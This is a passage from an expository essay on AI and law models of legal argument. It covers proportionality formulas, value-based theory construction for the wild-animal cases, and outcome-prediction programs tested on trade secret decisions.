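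Suppose a law requires health warnings on cigarettes. Health would suffer seriously without it (4), the law restricts the companies' freedom only lightly (1), both principles matter equally in the abstract, and the evidence is certain. W is then 4 and the law stands. If the claim that warnings protect health is merely not evidently false, the top of the fraction becomes 4 × ¼ = 1, which produces a stalemate. A complete ban supported by certain evidence would also produce a stalemate, because it would seriously restrict the companies' freedom (4).

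Under Alexy's formula, Tompkins and Livingston would each have had to give his own argument in *Pierson* less weight, because neither supported his predictions with evidence.

Sartor's later work connects proportionality to the models of legal argument. *Doing Justice to Rights and Values* (2010) treats constitutional rights as goals that a legislature must pursue, and evaluates the legislature's choice against the available alternatives. It includes deference, so a court can leave a law in place within a certain margin even if the court would have struck a different balance. *The Logic of Proportionality: Reasoning with Nonnumerical Magnitudes* restates suitability, necessity and proportionality as judgements about quantities without exact numbers, and requires new assessments to be consistent with precedent.

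*A dynamic model for balancing values* (Maranhão, de Souza and Sartor, 2021) again gives each value a weight. An action has an impact on each value, and factors intensify or reduce that impact. Adding up the weighted impacts shows whether a rule should permit or prohibit the action. The model also has eight operations that change the balance by adding or removing factors or values, so that a different rule results. A lawyer in *Young* who persuades the court to consider the defendant's livelihood makes such a change.

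Weights can be combined in ways other than adding. *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing* treats weighing as a kind of inference and studies operators that represent the weights of reasons by numbers. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for legal AI, cites Alexy's formula in support of working out the balance again for each query instead of treating legal meaning as fixed in advance.

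### Do the numbers hide the judgement?

Critics object that privacy and public safety are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. *Total Freedom* makes this objection to proportionality in general, and argues that courts which ask how intense or far-reaching an interference is stop asking whether it is right or wrong. On this view, the method assumes a common scale for all values and makes a moral choice look like a neutral measurement.

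A defender can reply that comparing two values in a particular case does not require a unit that measures them in every case. Few people need such a unit to see that a footprint on a beach matters less than a season's catch. Sartor's version of proportionality relies on comparisons like this, without exact numbers. Courts also have to decide, so a judge who refuses to weigh privacy against safety still protects one at the expense of the other. These replies work well when one side has much more at stake, but they help less in *Carney*, where the judges disagreed about how private a motor home is and whether the police had time to get a warrant.

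Bench-Capon and colleagues raise a narrower objection about explanation. If an analyst says that a search intrudes only weakly on privacy, a lawyer can dispute it by pointing to the judges' opinions. But if a program gives privacy a weight of 0.7 because that weight predicted past cases well, the justification is scientific rather than legal. They think this danger grows as methods of comparison become more sophisticated, even without numerical weights.

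Alexy's numbers are less exposed to this objection because they stand for words that a judge has to defend. When two principles conflict, their abstract weights are equal and the evidence is certain, the choice of numbers makes no difference, since "serious" beats "moderate" on any increasing scale. The choice can matter when several principles are on one side, because Alexy adds up their scores. Two moderate harms balance one serious harm on his scale of 1, 2 and 4, but outweigh it on a scale of 1, 2 and 3. A judge who could defend every rating of "moderate" and "serious" would therefore still need to give the losing party a reason for the scale.

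## Choosing between rival theories and value orders

In *Young*, the plaintiff can win with T2 and the defendant with T4b, and both theories explain *Pierson* and *Keeble*. Thorne McCarty, the designer of TAXMAN, wrote in 1995 that a lawyer in a hard case has to build a theory that produces the result the client wants, then persuade an audience that it is better than the opponent's. Bench-Capon and Sartor agree, so they need to explain what makes one theory better than another.

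### Criteria for a good theory

A theory should explain as many precedents as possible. T2 is better than T1 in this respect because it explains *Keeble* and everything that T1 explains. If two theories each explain a precedent that the other cannot, the judge has to weigh the precedents. A recent decision, or one from a higher court, may count for more.

A theory should also be consistent. Its rules may conflict, as long as its preferences settle which rule prevails, but the preferences must not contradict each other. A theory that ranks property above productivity, and productivity above less litigation, cannot also rank less litigation above property.

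Bench-Capon and Sartor also favour theories that are simple, meaning that they use few factors, and that have few arbitrary preferences. By all these criteria the plaintiff has the better theory of *Young*. T2 and T4b explain the same precedents, but T2 uses two factors instead of three. T2's only preference comes from *Keeble*, while T4b needs one that no precedent supports.

The objection to T2 is that it is unsafe. A theory is safer when it accounts for more of the factors in its cases, because an opponent can bring in any factor it leaves out. That factor may remove the support for a preference the theory depends on, as happened to T2 when the defendant pointed to Keeble's land. HYPO also favours safety, because the precedent most on point supports the most specific rule.

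### Keeble on common land

When Bench-Capon and Sartor add the plaintiff's land to T4b as a factor, the resulting theory, T5, is less simple but safer. It uses four factors instead of three to explain the same three cases. It is safer because it rests on a weaker conclusion from *Keeble*, that productivity and property together outweigh the value of less litigation, whereas T4b requires productivity to outweigh it alone.

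Suppose a man like Keeble sets up his decoys on common land, and someone like Hickeringill maliciously scares the ducks away. Under T4b the plaintiff wins, because his livelihood outweighs his lack of possession. T5 gives no answer, because it has no preference between those two considerations alone. The plaintiff could extend T5 to T5a, which ranks productivity above less litigation, and the defendant could extend it to T5b, which ranks them the other way round. No precedent supports either ranking once the land is taken into account. Bench-Capon and Sartor therefore expect the plaintiff to argue from T4b, under which he already wins, and the defendant to argue from T5b.

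If the court rules for the defendant, T4b can no longer explain all the decisions, which justifies the extra factor in T5b. If the court rules for the plaintiff, T4b explains everything more simply, and there is no reason to think the land ever mattered. This does not help the judge who must rule. Bench-Capon and Sartor advise going back to the earlier opinions. A theory should include a factor that courts have relied on, and can leave out one that might have been a reason but played no part.

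In this example, the opinions support both theories. Holt relied on the harm to Keeble's trade, and Berman and Hafner concluded that the land played no significant role. But Tompkins, quoted in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Legal case-based reasoning as practical reasoning*, thought the English court "laid much stress" on Keeble's possession of the ducks by virtue of his land. Tompkins was using the less reliable report of the case. A New York court that follows his reading has a reason to adopt T5, while an English court with the better report has a reason to keep T4b.

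### Scoring coherence

In *A Quantitative Approach to Theory Coherence* (2001), Bench-Capon and Sartor tried to measure how coherent a theory is. They adapted a method that the philosopher Paul Thagard had used to explain why scientists replace one theory with another. Thagard represents evidence and hypotheses as nodes in a network, with links between nodes that support each other or conflict. Each node has a value between −1 and 1. A program repeatedly updates each node's value using the values of the nodes linked to it, until the values settle.

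In the legal version, the nodes are cases, rules and preferences. Precedents start with a value of 1 and almost all other nodes with 0. In each cycle, a node loses a fixed amount, called the decay, normally 0.1. It also gains a share of each supporting node's value, usually 0.4, and loses 0.6 times the value of each conflicting node. When a theory includes a preference for one rule over another, that preference weakens only the losing rule's attack on the cases where the preferred rule prevails.

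T1's three nodes are *Pierson*, *Young* and the rule about possession. After one cycle, *Pierson* has fallen to 0.9, the rule has risen to 0.3 (0 − 0.1 + 0.4 × 1), and *Young* is at −0.1. The rule then passes on the support it gets from *Pierson*, and after seven cycles all three nodes have reached 1. The theory's score is the average of the final values.

| Theory | Winner in *Young* | Precedents explained | Arbitrary preferences | Researchers' own ranking | Score |
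|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | defendant | *Pierson* | none | fourth | 1.0 |
| T2 | plaintiff | both | none | third | 0.8 |
| T3c | defendant | both | one | second | 0.5 |
| T4b | defendant | both | one, ranking a set above its own subset | first | 0.47 |

The scores rank the theories in the reverse of the researchers' order. T1 gets full marks because it leaves out *Keeble* and so contains no conflict. In T2, seven of the nine nodes end at 1. The other two represent the possession rule's attacks on *Keeble* and *Young*, and the theory's preference reduces them to 0. They still count towards the average, so T2 loses marks for including an objection and answering it.

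The result for T3c makes more sense. No precedent supports its arbitrary preference, so decay lowers the preference to −1, and the defendant's victory in *Young* falls too. A lawyer built the theory to show that the defendant should win, but the network rejects that conclusion.

The same thing happens to T4b, because the defendant's livelihood is not a factor in any precedent. But when Bench-Capon and Sartor halved the decay to 0.05, the network accepted the defendant's victory and T4b scored 0.87, more than T2 or T3c had scored at the higher rate. They interpret decay as scepticism, with a higher rate requiring a closer connection between a claim and the evidence. The choice of rate determines whose theory looks better here, and no precedent supports 0.05 over 0.1, although a judge can fairly ask how sceptical to be about new factors.

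Bench-Capon and Sartor also put the rules and preferences from all four theories into one network, with both possible outcomes of *Young*. At the higher decay the network rejected both outcomes, and at the lower decay it accepted only the outcome for the defendant. They thought the network also showed that Keeble won because of his land, not his livelihood. But the paper's own list gives the surviving rule's label to livelihood, so this finding is unreliable.

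Bench-Capon and Sartor later wrote that the numbers largely matched their intuitions, which seems inconsistent with the table. They did recognise the method's main weaknesses. The score does not reflect how many cases a theory explains, the network contained none of the mistaken or outdated decisions found in any large case base, and nobody had checked whether lawyers would judge the theories the same way.

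A judge can compare two theories without scoring them. In Sartor's *Teleological arguments and theory-based dialectics* (2002), the winner is the party who can answer every theory the other side puts forward with a more coherent one, so leaving out an awkward case or factor is risky. But either T2 or T4b could count as the more coherent, depending on whether simplicity or safety matters more, and a judge who cannot settle that has to turn to the values themselves.

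### Arguments and audiences

Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) adds the order of values directly to a 1995 model by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. Dung's model disregards the content of arguments and records only which ones attack which others. An argument is acceptable if accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it. When two arguments attack each other and no other argument affects them, either is defensible, and the model provides no basis for choosing between them.

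Bench-Capon assigns each argument a value, written val(x), and adds a set of audiences. An audience is defined by its order of values, so two people who rank the values in the same way belong to the same audience. For an audience a:

x defeats y if and only if x attacks y and a does not prefer val(y) to val(x).

An attack fails if the audience prefers the value of the argument under attack. Otherwise it succeeds, even if both arguments have the same value or the audience has no preference between their values. Each audience then accepts a set of arguments that do not successfully attack one another and that together defend every member against outside attacks. The set cannot be enlarged without losing one of these properties.

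Three arguments are enough to represent the main dispute in *Young*:

- A: The plaintiff should win, because the court should protect his livelihood (productivity).
- B: The plaintiff should lose, because he never possessed the fish (less litigation).
- C: The defendant was earning a living too, so protecting livelihoods is no reason to favour the plaintiff (productivity).

A and B attack each other, and C attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so every audience accepts it. C has the same value as A, so it defeats A however an audience ranks the values. A is B's only attacker, so every audience accepts B too, and the defendant wins.

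If C is removed, the outcome depends on how the audience orders the values. If the audience puts productivity first, B's attack on A fails and A defeats B, so the plaintiff wins. If it puts reducing litigation first, the defendant wins.

| Audience | Accepts, with C | Accepts, without C |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity first | B and C | A |
| Less litigation first | B and C | B |
| No preference | B and C | either A or B |

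Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience must accept it, and subjectively acceptable if only some can. When C is included, B is objectively acceptable, so two judges with opposite priorities can agree on the result without settling which value matters more. There are k! possible orders of k values, so three values have six orders and five have 120. Checking every order is practical only when there are few values, but two are enough for many disputes.

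His main example is a moral case that the legal philosopher Jules Coleman had discussed. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin by accident and takes some from Carla's house while she is out. Hal argues that people may use others' property to save their own lives. Carla can object that he infringed her property rights, and he can reply that he did not if he compensates her. Every audience accepts that Hal may take the insulin and that he must pay. George Christie, another legal scholar, objects to requiring payment, because nobody should die for being poor. When Christie's argument is added, audiences that put property first still require payment and those that put life first do not, but all accept that Hal may take the insulin.

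Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest. If someone objects that Hal put Carla's life at risk, Hal can reply that she had plenty of insulin, and nobody can reject that reply by ranking life above fact.

### Agreement depends on the list of arguments

The three-argument version of *Young* assumes that C attacks A but A does not attack C. This is reasonable, because A does not rebut the point that the defendant was working too. But the plaintiff could obviously reply that the defendant competed unfairly.

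Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley, in *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument* (2005), include that answer in a larger model of the wild animal cases. In *Young*, four of their arguments attack one another in a circle:

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff had no possession | clear law | the competition was unfair |
| The competition was unfair | economic activity | the defendant was a competitor |
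| The defendant was a competitor | economic activity | the plaintiff's efforts promised success |
| The plaintiff's efforts promised success | clear law | the plaintiff had no possession |

For an audience that puts clear law first, the argument from the defendant's competition cannot defeat the argument from the plaintiff's efforts, so the argument from efforts defeats the objection about possession. For an audience that puts economic activity first, the objection about possession cannot defeat the charge of unfairness. That charge defeats the argument from competition, so the argument from efforts again defeats the objection about possession. The plaintiff wins under both orders, whereas with A, B and C the defendant won under both.

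The defendant can answer the charge of unfairness by adding that regulating competition is a matter for the legislature. On Bench-Capon and colleagues' account, this is how the defendant in *Young* won. The argument promotes a further value, that courts should not make law, and an audience that ranks this value above economic activity can reject the charge. In the whaling case *Ghen v Rich*, the same argument fails for every audience because the court was upholding an established industry custom. The argument from custom has equal value, since upholding a custom does not make new law.

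So an argument is objectively acceptable if every audience must accept it given the arguments on the list. Judges with different values may appear to agree only because they have not yet heard an argument that would divide them.

Ranking values also leaves out disagreements about which values count at all. In the same paper, Bench-Capon and colleagues reconstruct *Pierson* with four software agents that have different beliefs and values. Two represent Tompkins and Livingston, and the others represent someone who wants to protect fox hunting as a sport and someone who wants to abolish it as cruel. Livingston's agent ranks public benefit above less litigation. Tompkins's agent denies that public benefit is a value the court should consider, rather than ranking it lower. Livingston's agent and the pro-hunting agent both find for Post, but the pro-hunting agent does so because Pierson interfered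 maliciously. Tompkins's agent and the anti-hunting agent find for Pierson.

### The judge and the community's values

If the result depends on the audience, someone has to decide which audience counts. Bench-Capon takes his answer from the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who argued that people can disagree about a decision without making a logical error, and that an argument persuades by appealing to its audience's values. In Perelman's account, the parties to a lawsuit appeal to different values, and the judge is guided by the values the legislature wants to protect. The judge then has to justify the choice to the parties, fellow judges and the public.

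Bench-Capon (2001), in *Truth and Consequence*, asks whether this only replaces the earlier models' unexplained ranking of rules with an unexplained ranking of values, which seems no better. He answers that judges do not usually debate the ranking of values. They are supposed to share their society's priorities and reason from them, and public criticism is supposed to correct them if they fall behind.

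He gives the example of cases, analysed by the legal theorist Robert Moles, about who could occupy the marital home after domestic violence. Courts at first put protecting property above all else. Their decisions caused much public debate, and the courts came to give priority to a home where a woman could bring up her children free from violence. This supports Bench-Capon's description of how judges' values change. It also shows that for a time the judges applied an order of values that much of the public rejected, so a court's order is only a rough guide to the community's.

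Bench-Capon thinks this explains why people are hostile to the idea of a computer judge. He writes that a machine could apply the law and the logic of past decisions, but that reflecting a community's values requires living in it. He notes that people often make a similar complaint about human judges. The objection is strongest when values are changing. A program that had inferred its value order from the early cases about the marital home would have kept putting property first, because nothing in those cases would have shown that the public no longer agreed.

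### Values that change with time and place

The outcomes of the domestic violence cases changed because the order of values changed. Outcomes can also change while the order stays the same, as in Bench-Capon and Sartor's example, where hunting may no longer promote productivity.

In either situation, the case base will contain opposite decisions on the same factors, and no consistent theory in the basic model can explain both. To handle changed effects, Sartor adds dates to factor descriptions. A theory could then include the claim that protecting hunters promoted productivity in 1707 but does not today, which would explain why Keeble won and a modern hunter should lose.

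Dates also let lawyers easily dismiss an awkward precedent by claiming that times have changed. A claim that hunting now destroys more jobs than it supports can be checked against economic evidence. It is harder to show that a community now ranks productivity below some other value, and citing only the decision that went the wrong way does not show it.

Orders of values also differ between jurisdictions. The theories of *Young* assume that an English court in 1707 and a New York court in 1805 ordered values in the same way, but neither court's decision supports this.

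### Can a judge rationalise any result?

A sceptic can object that these models let judges decide however they like and find a theory afterwards. Bench-Capon nearly concedes this when he writes that a judge's preference should be rational, "or at least capable of rationalization". In *The Missing Link Revisited*, he explains that he calls a decision rational if reasons can be given for it, even if those reasons do not determine the result. In *Young*, a judge could base an opinion for the plaintiff on T2 or one for the defendant on T4b.

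Bench-Capon and Sartor reply that a theory makes its arbitrary preferences explicit, so everyone can see where the parties disagree. This works well against T3c, because the losing side knows what to attack on appeal. Later litigants can also cite the preference against parties the judge would have liked to help.

The reply works less well when a judge leaves something out. T1 contains no arbitrary preferences because it omits *Keeble*. T4b decides the case of the decoys on common land without an arbitrary preference only because it leaves out Keeble's land. Whether a preference counts as arbitrary therefore depends on which cases and factors the theory includes, and nothing in the theory indicates which ones are missing.

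An opposing lawyer can supply the warning by adding the missing case or factor, so the omission is exposed only if there is an opponent able to answer. The opponent can add a factor only if the model includes it. Malice is not one of the four factors in the basic model, so a judge could ignore it in the case of the decoys on common land, and neither party could use the model to object.

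## Tests on decided trade secret cases

One way to choose between rival theories is to go back to the judges' opinions. Another is to withhold the outcomes of a group of decided cases and count how many each theory predicts correctly. Researchers ran this second test on the trade secret cases they already knew from HYPO and CATO.

### Issue-Based Prediction

Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley published Issue-Based Prediction, or IBP, in 2003. It uses CATO's factors but first divides a dispute into five issues, which come from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that many American courts have adopted. The issues are whether the information was valuable, whether the plaintiff kept it secret, whether the parties had a confidential relationship, whether the defendant used the information, and whether the defendant got it by improper means. Logic connects them:

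plaintiff wins = (valuable **and** kept secret) **and** (improper means **or** (confidential relationship **and** used))

*Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016) describes how the program decides an issue. If every relevant factor favours one side, that side wins the issue. If the factors conflict, the program retrieves the precedents that contain all of them and predicts a win for the side that won more of those cases. When some precedents went the other way, it tries to explain them by a knockout factor, one usually strong enough to decide a case alone. A precedent decided by a knockout factor from another issue provides little evidence about this one. If the program can't explain the exceptions, it abstains, and if it finds no precedents, it widens the search.

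Two of the knockout factors are that the plaintiff disclosed the secret in a public forum and that it took no security measures. IBP also marks some factors, such as disclosure in negotiations, as weak because they seldom affect the outcome.

Grabmair traces IBP through *Dynamics*, a 1980 Massachusetts case. The plaintiff had a unique product, had taken precautions and had the defendant sign a nondisclosure agreement. But the agreement did not specify what was confidential, and the plaintiff had disclosed its information in a public forum. IBP decides the issue of a confidential relationship for the plaintiff because of the agreement. It ignores the agreement's vagueness, which none of its issues covers. On secrecy, the precautions and the agreement conflict with the public disclosure. IBP finds four precedents with the same conflict, and defendants won all of them. On value, the unique product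 conflicts with the public disclosure, and the defendant also won the one matching precedent. The plaintiff needed to win on both secrecy and value, so IBP correctly predicts that the plaintiff lost.

Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues reproduce the results of Brüninghaus and Ashley's comparison on 186 cases. The comparison included versions of HYPO and CATO adapted for prediction, and Naive Bayes, a standard statistical method that treats each factor as a separate piece of evidence.

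| Program | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, % of all cases | Right, % of cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91.4 | 91.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 161 | 25 | 0 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| CATO | 152 | 19 | 22 | 77.8 | 88.9 |
| HYPO | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68.3 | 93.4 |

(CATO's counts add up to 193, so its row is only approximate.)

HYPO was the most reliable program when it gave an answer, but it gave none in more than a quarter of the cases, which a court can't do. With random guesses in those 50 cases, it would have been right in about 82 per cent of all cases. IBP answered 49 more cases than HYPO, with 43 more right answers and six more wrong ones.

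Both the issues and the precedents contributed to this. A version of IBP that kept the issues but consulted no precedents abstained in 38 cases. The issues help by reducing the number of possible comparisons that the precedents need to cover. CATO's 26 factors allow about 67 million comparisons. If each of the five issues instead had three factors a side, there would be 2³ × 2³ = 64 possible comparisons per issue and 320 in total, fewer than twice the number of cases. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues point out that this works only because the issues combine by "and" and "or". If a court could weigh a strong win on one issue against a loss on another, the number of comparisons would multiply again.

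### Three theories of the same cases

IBP does not use values. In *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005) tested whether Bench-Capon and Sartor's theories, which do, could also predict case outcomes. Their program, CATE, let a user build a theory with the constructors, checked that the theory's preferences were consistent, and turned it into a program that could decide cases.

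They assigned each of CATO's factors to one of five values: confidentiality agreements, reasonable efforts to protect a secret, legitimate means of competition, discouraging questionable means, and the material worth of the secret. They built and refined three theories using 14 cases, seven won by each side, and tested them on another 18.

The "safe" theory makes the fewest assumptions. It uses four precedents and assumes only that, in each, all the winner's factors together outweighed all the loser's.

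The "simple" theory uses as few factors as possible. Five are enough to give every winner in the cases used to build the theory at least one factor in its favour. With those five, only two of the cases contain a conflict, and the outcomes of those two determine the theory's preferences.

To build the "value-driven" theory, Chorley and Bench-Capon first ranked the values by common sense, then looked for precedents to support each step. They put confidentiality agreements at the top, because properly drafted agreements would prevent most disputes. Legitimate means came next, then reasonable efforts, then the other two. They acknowledge that lawyers might not work this way, since lawyers prefer to compare values on the facts of a particular case. They also say the method is closer to how politicians make law.

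The table gives the errors when each theory used all 26 factors. An error is a wrong answer or no answer.

| Theory | Building cases (14), highest-ranked factor decides | Test cases (18), highest-ranked factor decides | Test cases (18), values on both sides cancel | All 32 cases, factors weighted and added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Simple | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Value-driven | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

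The theories fit the cases used to build them almost perfectly, partly because Chorley and Bench-Capon kept adjusting the order of factors within each value to improve the fit. These adjustments did not always help with new cases. In one version of the safe theory, correcting the last error among the building cases raised the errors on the test cases from three to six.

The test results look weaker still when compared with predicting a plaintiff win every time. That would have produced four errors, because plaintiffs won 14 of the 18 test cases. Of the table's six results for theories that relied on ranked values, only one is better, by a single case.

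The tests also did little to identify the right order of values. Based on *Space Aero*, the simple theory ranks legitimate means above reasonable efforts, and based on *Ecologix*, it ranks reasonable efforts above confidentiality agreements. This puts agreements below both, whereas the value-driven theory puts them first. When each theory used only the factors it was built from, and the highest-ranked factor decided each case, the simple theory made five errors on the test cases and the value-driven theory made six.

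Adding the remaining factors, each ranked purely by its value, cut the value-driven theory's errors from six to four but raised the simple theory's from five to six. Chorley and Bench-Capon take such improvements as evidence that a factor's importance depends on its value, as Bench-Capon and Sartor had proposed. This is some evidence, but the improvements amount to two or three cases, and the safe theory got one more test case wrong with its extra factors.

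### Adding up the Scientology case

Chorley and Bench-Capon also weighted the values. For the value-driven theory, they gave questionable means and material worth a weight of 0.1, then doubled the weight and added 0.1 at each step up the order. So reasonable efforts got 0.3, legitimate means 0.7 and confidentiality agreements 1.5.

A case called *Scientology* shows how the sum works. The defendant won it.

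| Factors for the plaintiff | Weight | Factors for the defendant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant agreed not to disclose | 1.5 | Competitors knew the information | 0.7 |
| Plaintiff took security measures | 0.3 | Information was about customers and suppliers | 0.7 |
| Outsiders were bound to secrecy | 0.3 | Plaintiff told outsiders | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.1 | Total | 1.7 |

The theory wrongly predicts a win for the plaintiff, almost entirely because of the confidentiality agreement. But an agreement to keep something secret has little point when competitors already know it.

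Chorley and Bench-Capon corrected the result by using IBP's classification of which factors are strong. They multiplied the weight of a knockout factor by ten and divided the weight of a weak one by ten. Competitors' knowledge is a knockout factor, so its weight is now 7, and telling outsiders is a weak factor, so its weight is 0.03. The defendant now wins by 7.73 to 2.1. This correction comes from an expert's reading of the cases, not from the ranking of the five values.

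They concluded that weights work better than ranks and that all the factors in a case should count. This is doubtful for the value-driven theory. Its weights are so steep that adding them up, with each value counted once, must give the same winners as Prakken's rule, which cancels shared values and lets the highest remaining one decide. That rule made three errors. The paper reports two for the weighted version, but its printed weights and factor lists give three, in *Scientology*, *Mineral Deposits* and *CMI*. Counting every factor separately corrects *CMI* but gets *MBL* wrong, so there are still three. The sample weights printed for the safe theory also produce more errors than the one reported in the table. The exact counts are therefore weak evidence, but the general finding that factors differ in strength is plausible and agrees with the experience of IBP.

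Chorley and Bench-Capon got their best result by ranking the factors for each value from strongest to weakest and giving each factor a share of the value's weight. For the value of reasonable efforts, for example, having no security measures counted 0.3 for the defendant and disclosure in negotiations only 0.03. The safe theory and the value-driven theory then each made one error in 32 cases. But they had adjusted the factors' positions on the scale until they found the best ones, so the result shows how well such a scheme can be made to fit the cases, not how well it predicts.

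### Letting the program build the theory

When people choose the precedents and preferences, hindsight can easily influence their choices. Chorley and Bench-Capon's next program, AGATHA, builds the theories itself. It treats this as a game in which the plaintiff and the defendant take turns making moves from HYPO and CATO, such as citing a precedent or distinguishing one. Each move applies some of the constructors, so the players produce a theory as they argue. The number of possible games grows very quickly, so AGATHA scores the theories and uses A*, a standard search method, to explore the most promising lines of play first.

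On the same 32 cases, AGATHA got 29 right with this search and 30 when it searched exhaustively from the largest number of starting cases. The higher score is 94 per cent, slightly above IBP's 91, but 32 cases are far too few to show which is more accurate. Even if the cases had been drawn at random from all trade secret disputes, a score of 30 would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 80 to 98 per cent.

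ANGELIC, a method developed at Liverpool, goes further in IBP's direction. As Atkinson describes it, it uses a hierarchy like CATO's, with the outcome of the case at the top. Each item above the bottom layer has an acceptance condition, which is a rule for accepting or rejecting it based on the items directly beneath it. The condition for "the information is a trade secret" might be that the information was valuable and the plaintiff kept it secret. The method does not use values or any general weighing of one side against the other.

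When the Liverpool researchers encoded CATO's hierarchy in this form, the program got 25 of the 32 cases right, or 78 per cent. Always answering "plaintiff" would have scored 66 per cent. The researchers then reread the decisions the program had got wrong, revised the model, and got 31 right, the highest percentage in Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues' comparison. Rereading the decisions is a sensible way to improve a model, and CATO's hierarchy needed some work before it could predict outcomes because it was meant for teaching students. But the second score comes from the same cases that prompted the changes, so the first is probably a better guide to how the program would have done on a new dispute.

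The Liverpool researchers Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon later extended the trade secrets model, in *ANGELIC Secrets* (2016), towards the facts from which an analyst infers that a factor is present.

### Learning the trade-offs

Grabmair's program, VJAP, combines the issues with four values: the plaintiff's interest in its property, its interest in confidentiality, fair competition, and everyone's freedom to use public information. A factor can affect a value in six ways, by making the interest more legitimate, making it less legitimate, protecting it, waiving it, interfering with it, or leaving it alone. For example, a unique product makes the plaintiff's property interest more legitimate, and disclosing the secret in negotiations partly waives that interest.

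VJAP mostly weighs values within an issue instead of across the whole case. Grabmair explains why with the example of a rule against animals in a park. Whoever made the rule has already decided that keeping animals out matters more than the burden on their owners, and a court shouldn't reopen that decision for every dog. But if a blind visitor brings a guide dog, the visitor's lawyer can argue that it is not an "animal" under the rule, because counting it as one would keep the visitor out. The court then weighs values only to decide what "animal" means, and the rule stays in force.

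The equivalent question in trade secrets law is whether the plaintiff in *Dynamics* did enough to keep its secret, given its precautions and the public disclosure. VJAP builds a network of arguments about each such question, including arguments from precedents that struck a similar balance and objections based on the differences. It gives each factor's effect on each value a weight, which it learns by repeated adjustment against past cases. It then passes a degree of confidence up through the network to reach a prediction. No one needs to mark the knockout factors. If a weakness on one issue is serious enough, the program can argue that strengths on another make up for it, which IBP's logic rules out.

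Grabmair (2017), in *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes*, reports that VJAP's predictions were competitive with those of common machine learning methods, which produce no legal arguments. He cautions in his dissertation that the case base was too small for a statistically rigorous assessment.

### Who writes the list of factors?

All these programs started from lists of factors that people wrote after reading the judges' opinions. Those people knew the outcome, and a judge who has decided for one side tends to describe the facts that support the decision. A lawyer advising a client before trial has no such opinion to work from. The scores therefore measure how well the programs recover a decision from a description influenced by that decision, which is easier than predicting an undecided case.

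If no factor in a case bears on whether the information was valuable, VJAP, like IBP, assumes that the defendant conceded the point. Grabmair justifies this by noting that judges leave out what nobody disputed. That is reasonable for a published opinion, but a lawyer's notes may omit the point just because nobody has asked about it yet.

Projects have also described the same case differently. In HYPO's case base, the plaintiff in *Space Aero* had taken security measures, but the list that Chorley and Bench-Capon used gives the case the factor "no security measures". Both descriptions may be right, if the precautions were so slight that CATO's analysis counted them as none, but the choice between them affects the score. CATE's theories kept getting *Space Aero* wrong when they used IBP's strong and weak factors. Chorley and Bench-Capon suggest that this was because the case has a knockout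 factor on each side, the defendant's being the lack of security measures.

Almost every version got *Mineral Deposits* wrong. The defendant had taken the product apart to see how it worked, which is normally allowed, but the plaintiff had lent it the product in confidence. None of the listed factors covers that. Chorley and Bench-Capon suggest that the existing factors do not suit the case, and observe that without it and *Space Aero*, most weighted versions of the safe theory make no errors. They had also left out some cases that Aleven had flagged as problematic. Researchers have good reasons to set such cases aside when comparing methods, but courts still have to decide them, and these are the cases where lawyers would most want help.

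More cases would make the scores more reliable, but analysing them by hand is slow, and Bench-Capon doubts that many researchers would analyse the hundreds or thousands that statistical methods need. Researchers can use many more cases where an office already records its decisions in a standard form. Nouwens, Borg and Prakken tested several methods on more than 30,000 decisions by the Dutch agency that assesses whether people are medically fit to drive. The most accurate method combined traditional case-based reasoning with formal models of how precedents bind.

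### Did values help?

None of these tests shows that adding values improved prediction over grouping factors by legal issue. They couldn't easily have shown it, because the two groupings were nearly the same. Chorley and Bench-Capon defend their five values partly by matching them to IBP's five issues:

| Value in CATE | Issue in IBP |
|---|---|
| Material worth | Information valuable |
| Reasonable efforts | Secrecy maintained |
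| Legitimate means | Information used |
| Confidentiality agreements | Confidential relationship |
| Questionable means | Improper means |

A different set of four values, including less litigation and fair competition, did slightly worse. In this set, a factor could promote more than one value. The best weighted versions made two errors in 32 cases, compared with one for the original five values. One explanation in the paper is that the new values were no longer connected to the issues in the Restatement.

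The larger difference is in how the programs combine the groups. In *Scientology*, the value-driven theory let a good confidentiality agreement make up for the fact that competitors knew the information. IBP's logic doesn't allow this, because the competitors' knowledge is the only factor in the case that bears on whether the information was valuable. The defendant therefore wins that issue, which decides the case. The same reasoning gives the right result in *CMI* and *MBL*, the other two defendants' victories that the weighted sums got wrong. In these cases the structure of the law matters more than any ranking of values, and it could be taken from the Restatement without inferring anything from precedents.

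Values might still be useful within an issue, where the factors conflict and the Restatement gives no rule, and this is where VJAP uses them. Values also give reasons that a program can put into words, which matters because a correct prediction may come with a poor justification. In *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) complain that more recent systems, which classify outcomes directly from text, often give no usable justification in terms of legal concepts.

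A theory with values can have the same fault. Chorley and Bench-Capon say that their theories "explain" a case as a scientist would, by predicting its outcome, while a lawyer expects a reasoned argument from statutes, precedents and doctrine. Mason, the inventor of Lynchburg Lemonade, won his case, and both the simple and the value-driven theory predict that he would. Under the simple theory, he wins because his drink was unique, which is the most important consideration in that theory. Under the value-driven theory, he wins because the distillery's agent knew the recipe was confidential. If a court adopted the first reason, it would help later plaintiffs with unusual products. The second reason would help plaintiffs who had confided in someone, even if the information was quite ordinary.

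## How far past decisions bind the next judge

The reason a court gives for Mason's victory helps later plaintiffs only as far as later judges have to respect it. The programs in the last section predicted winners but did not distinguish cases a judge must decide one way from cases a judge may decide either way.

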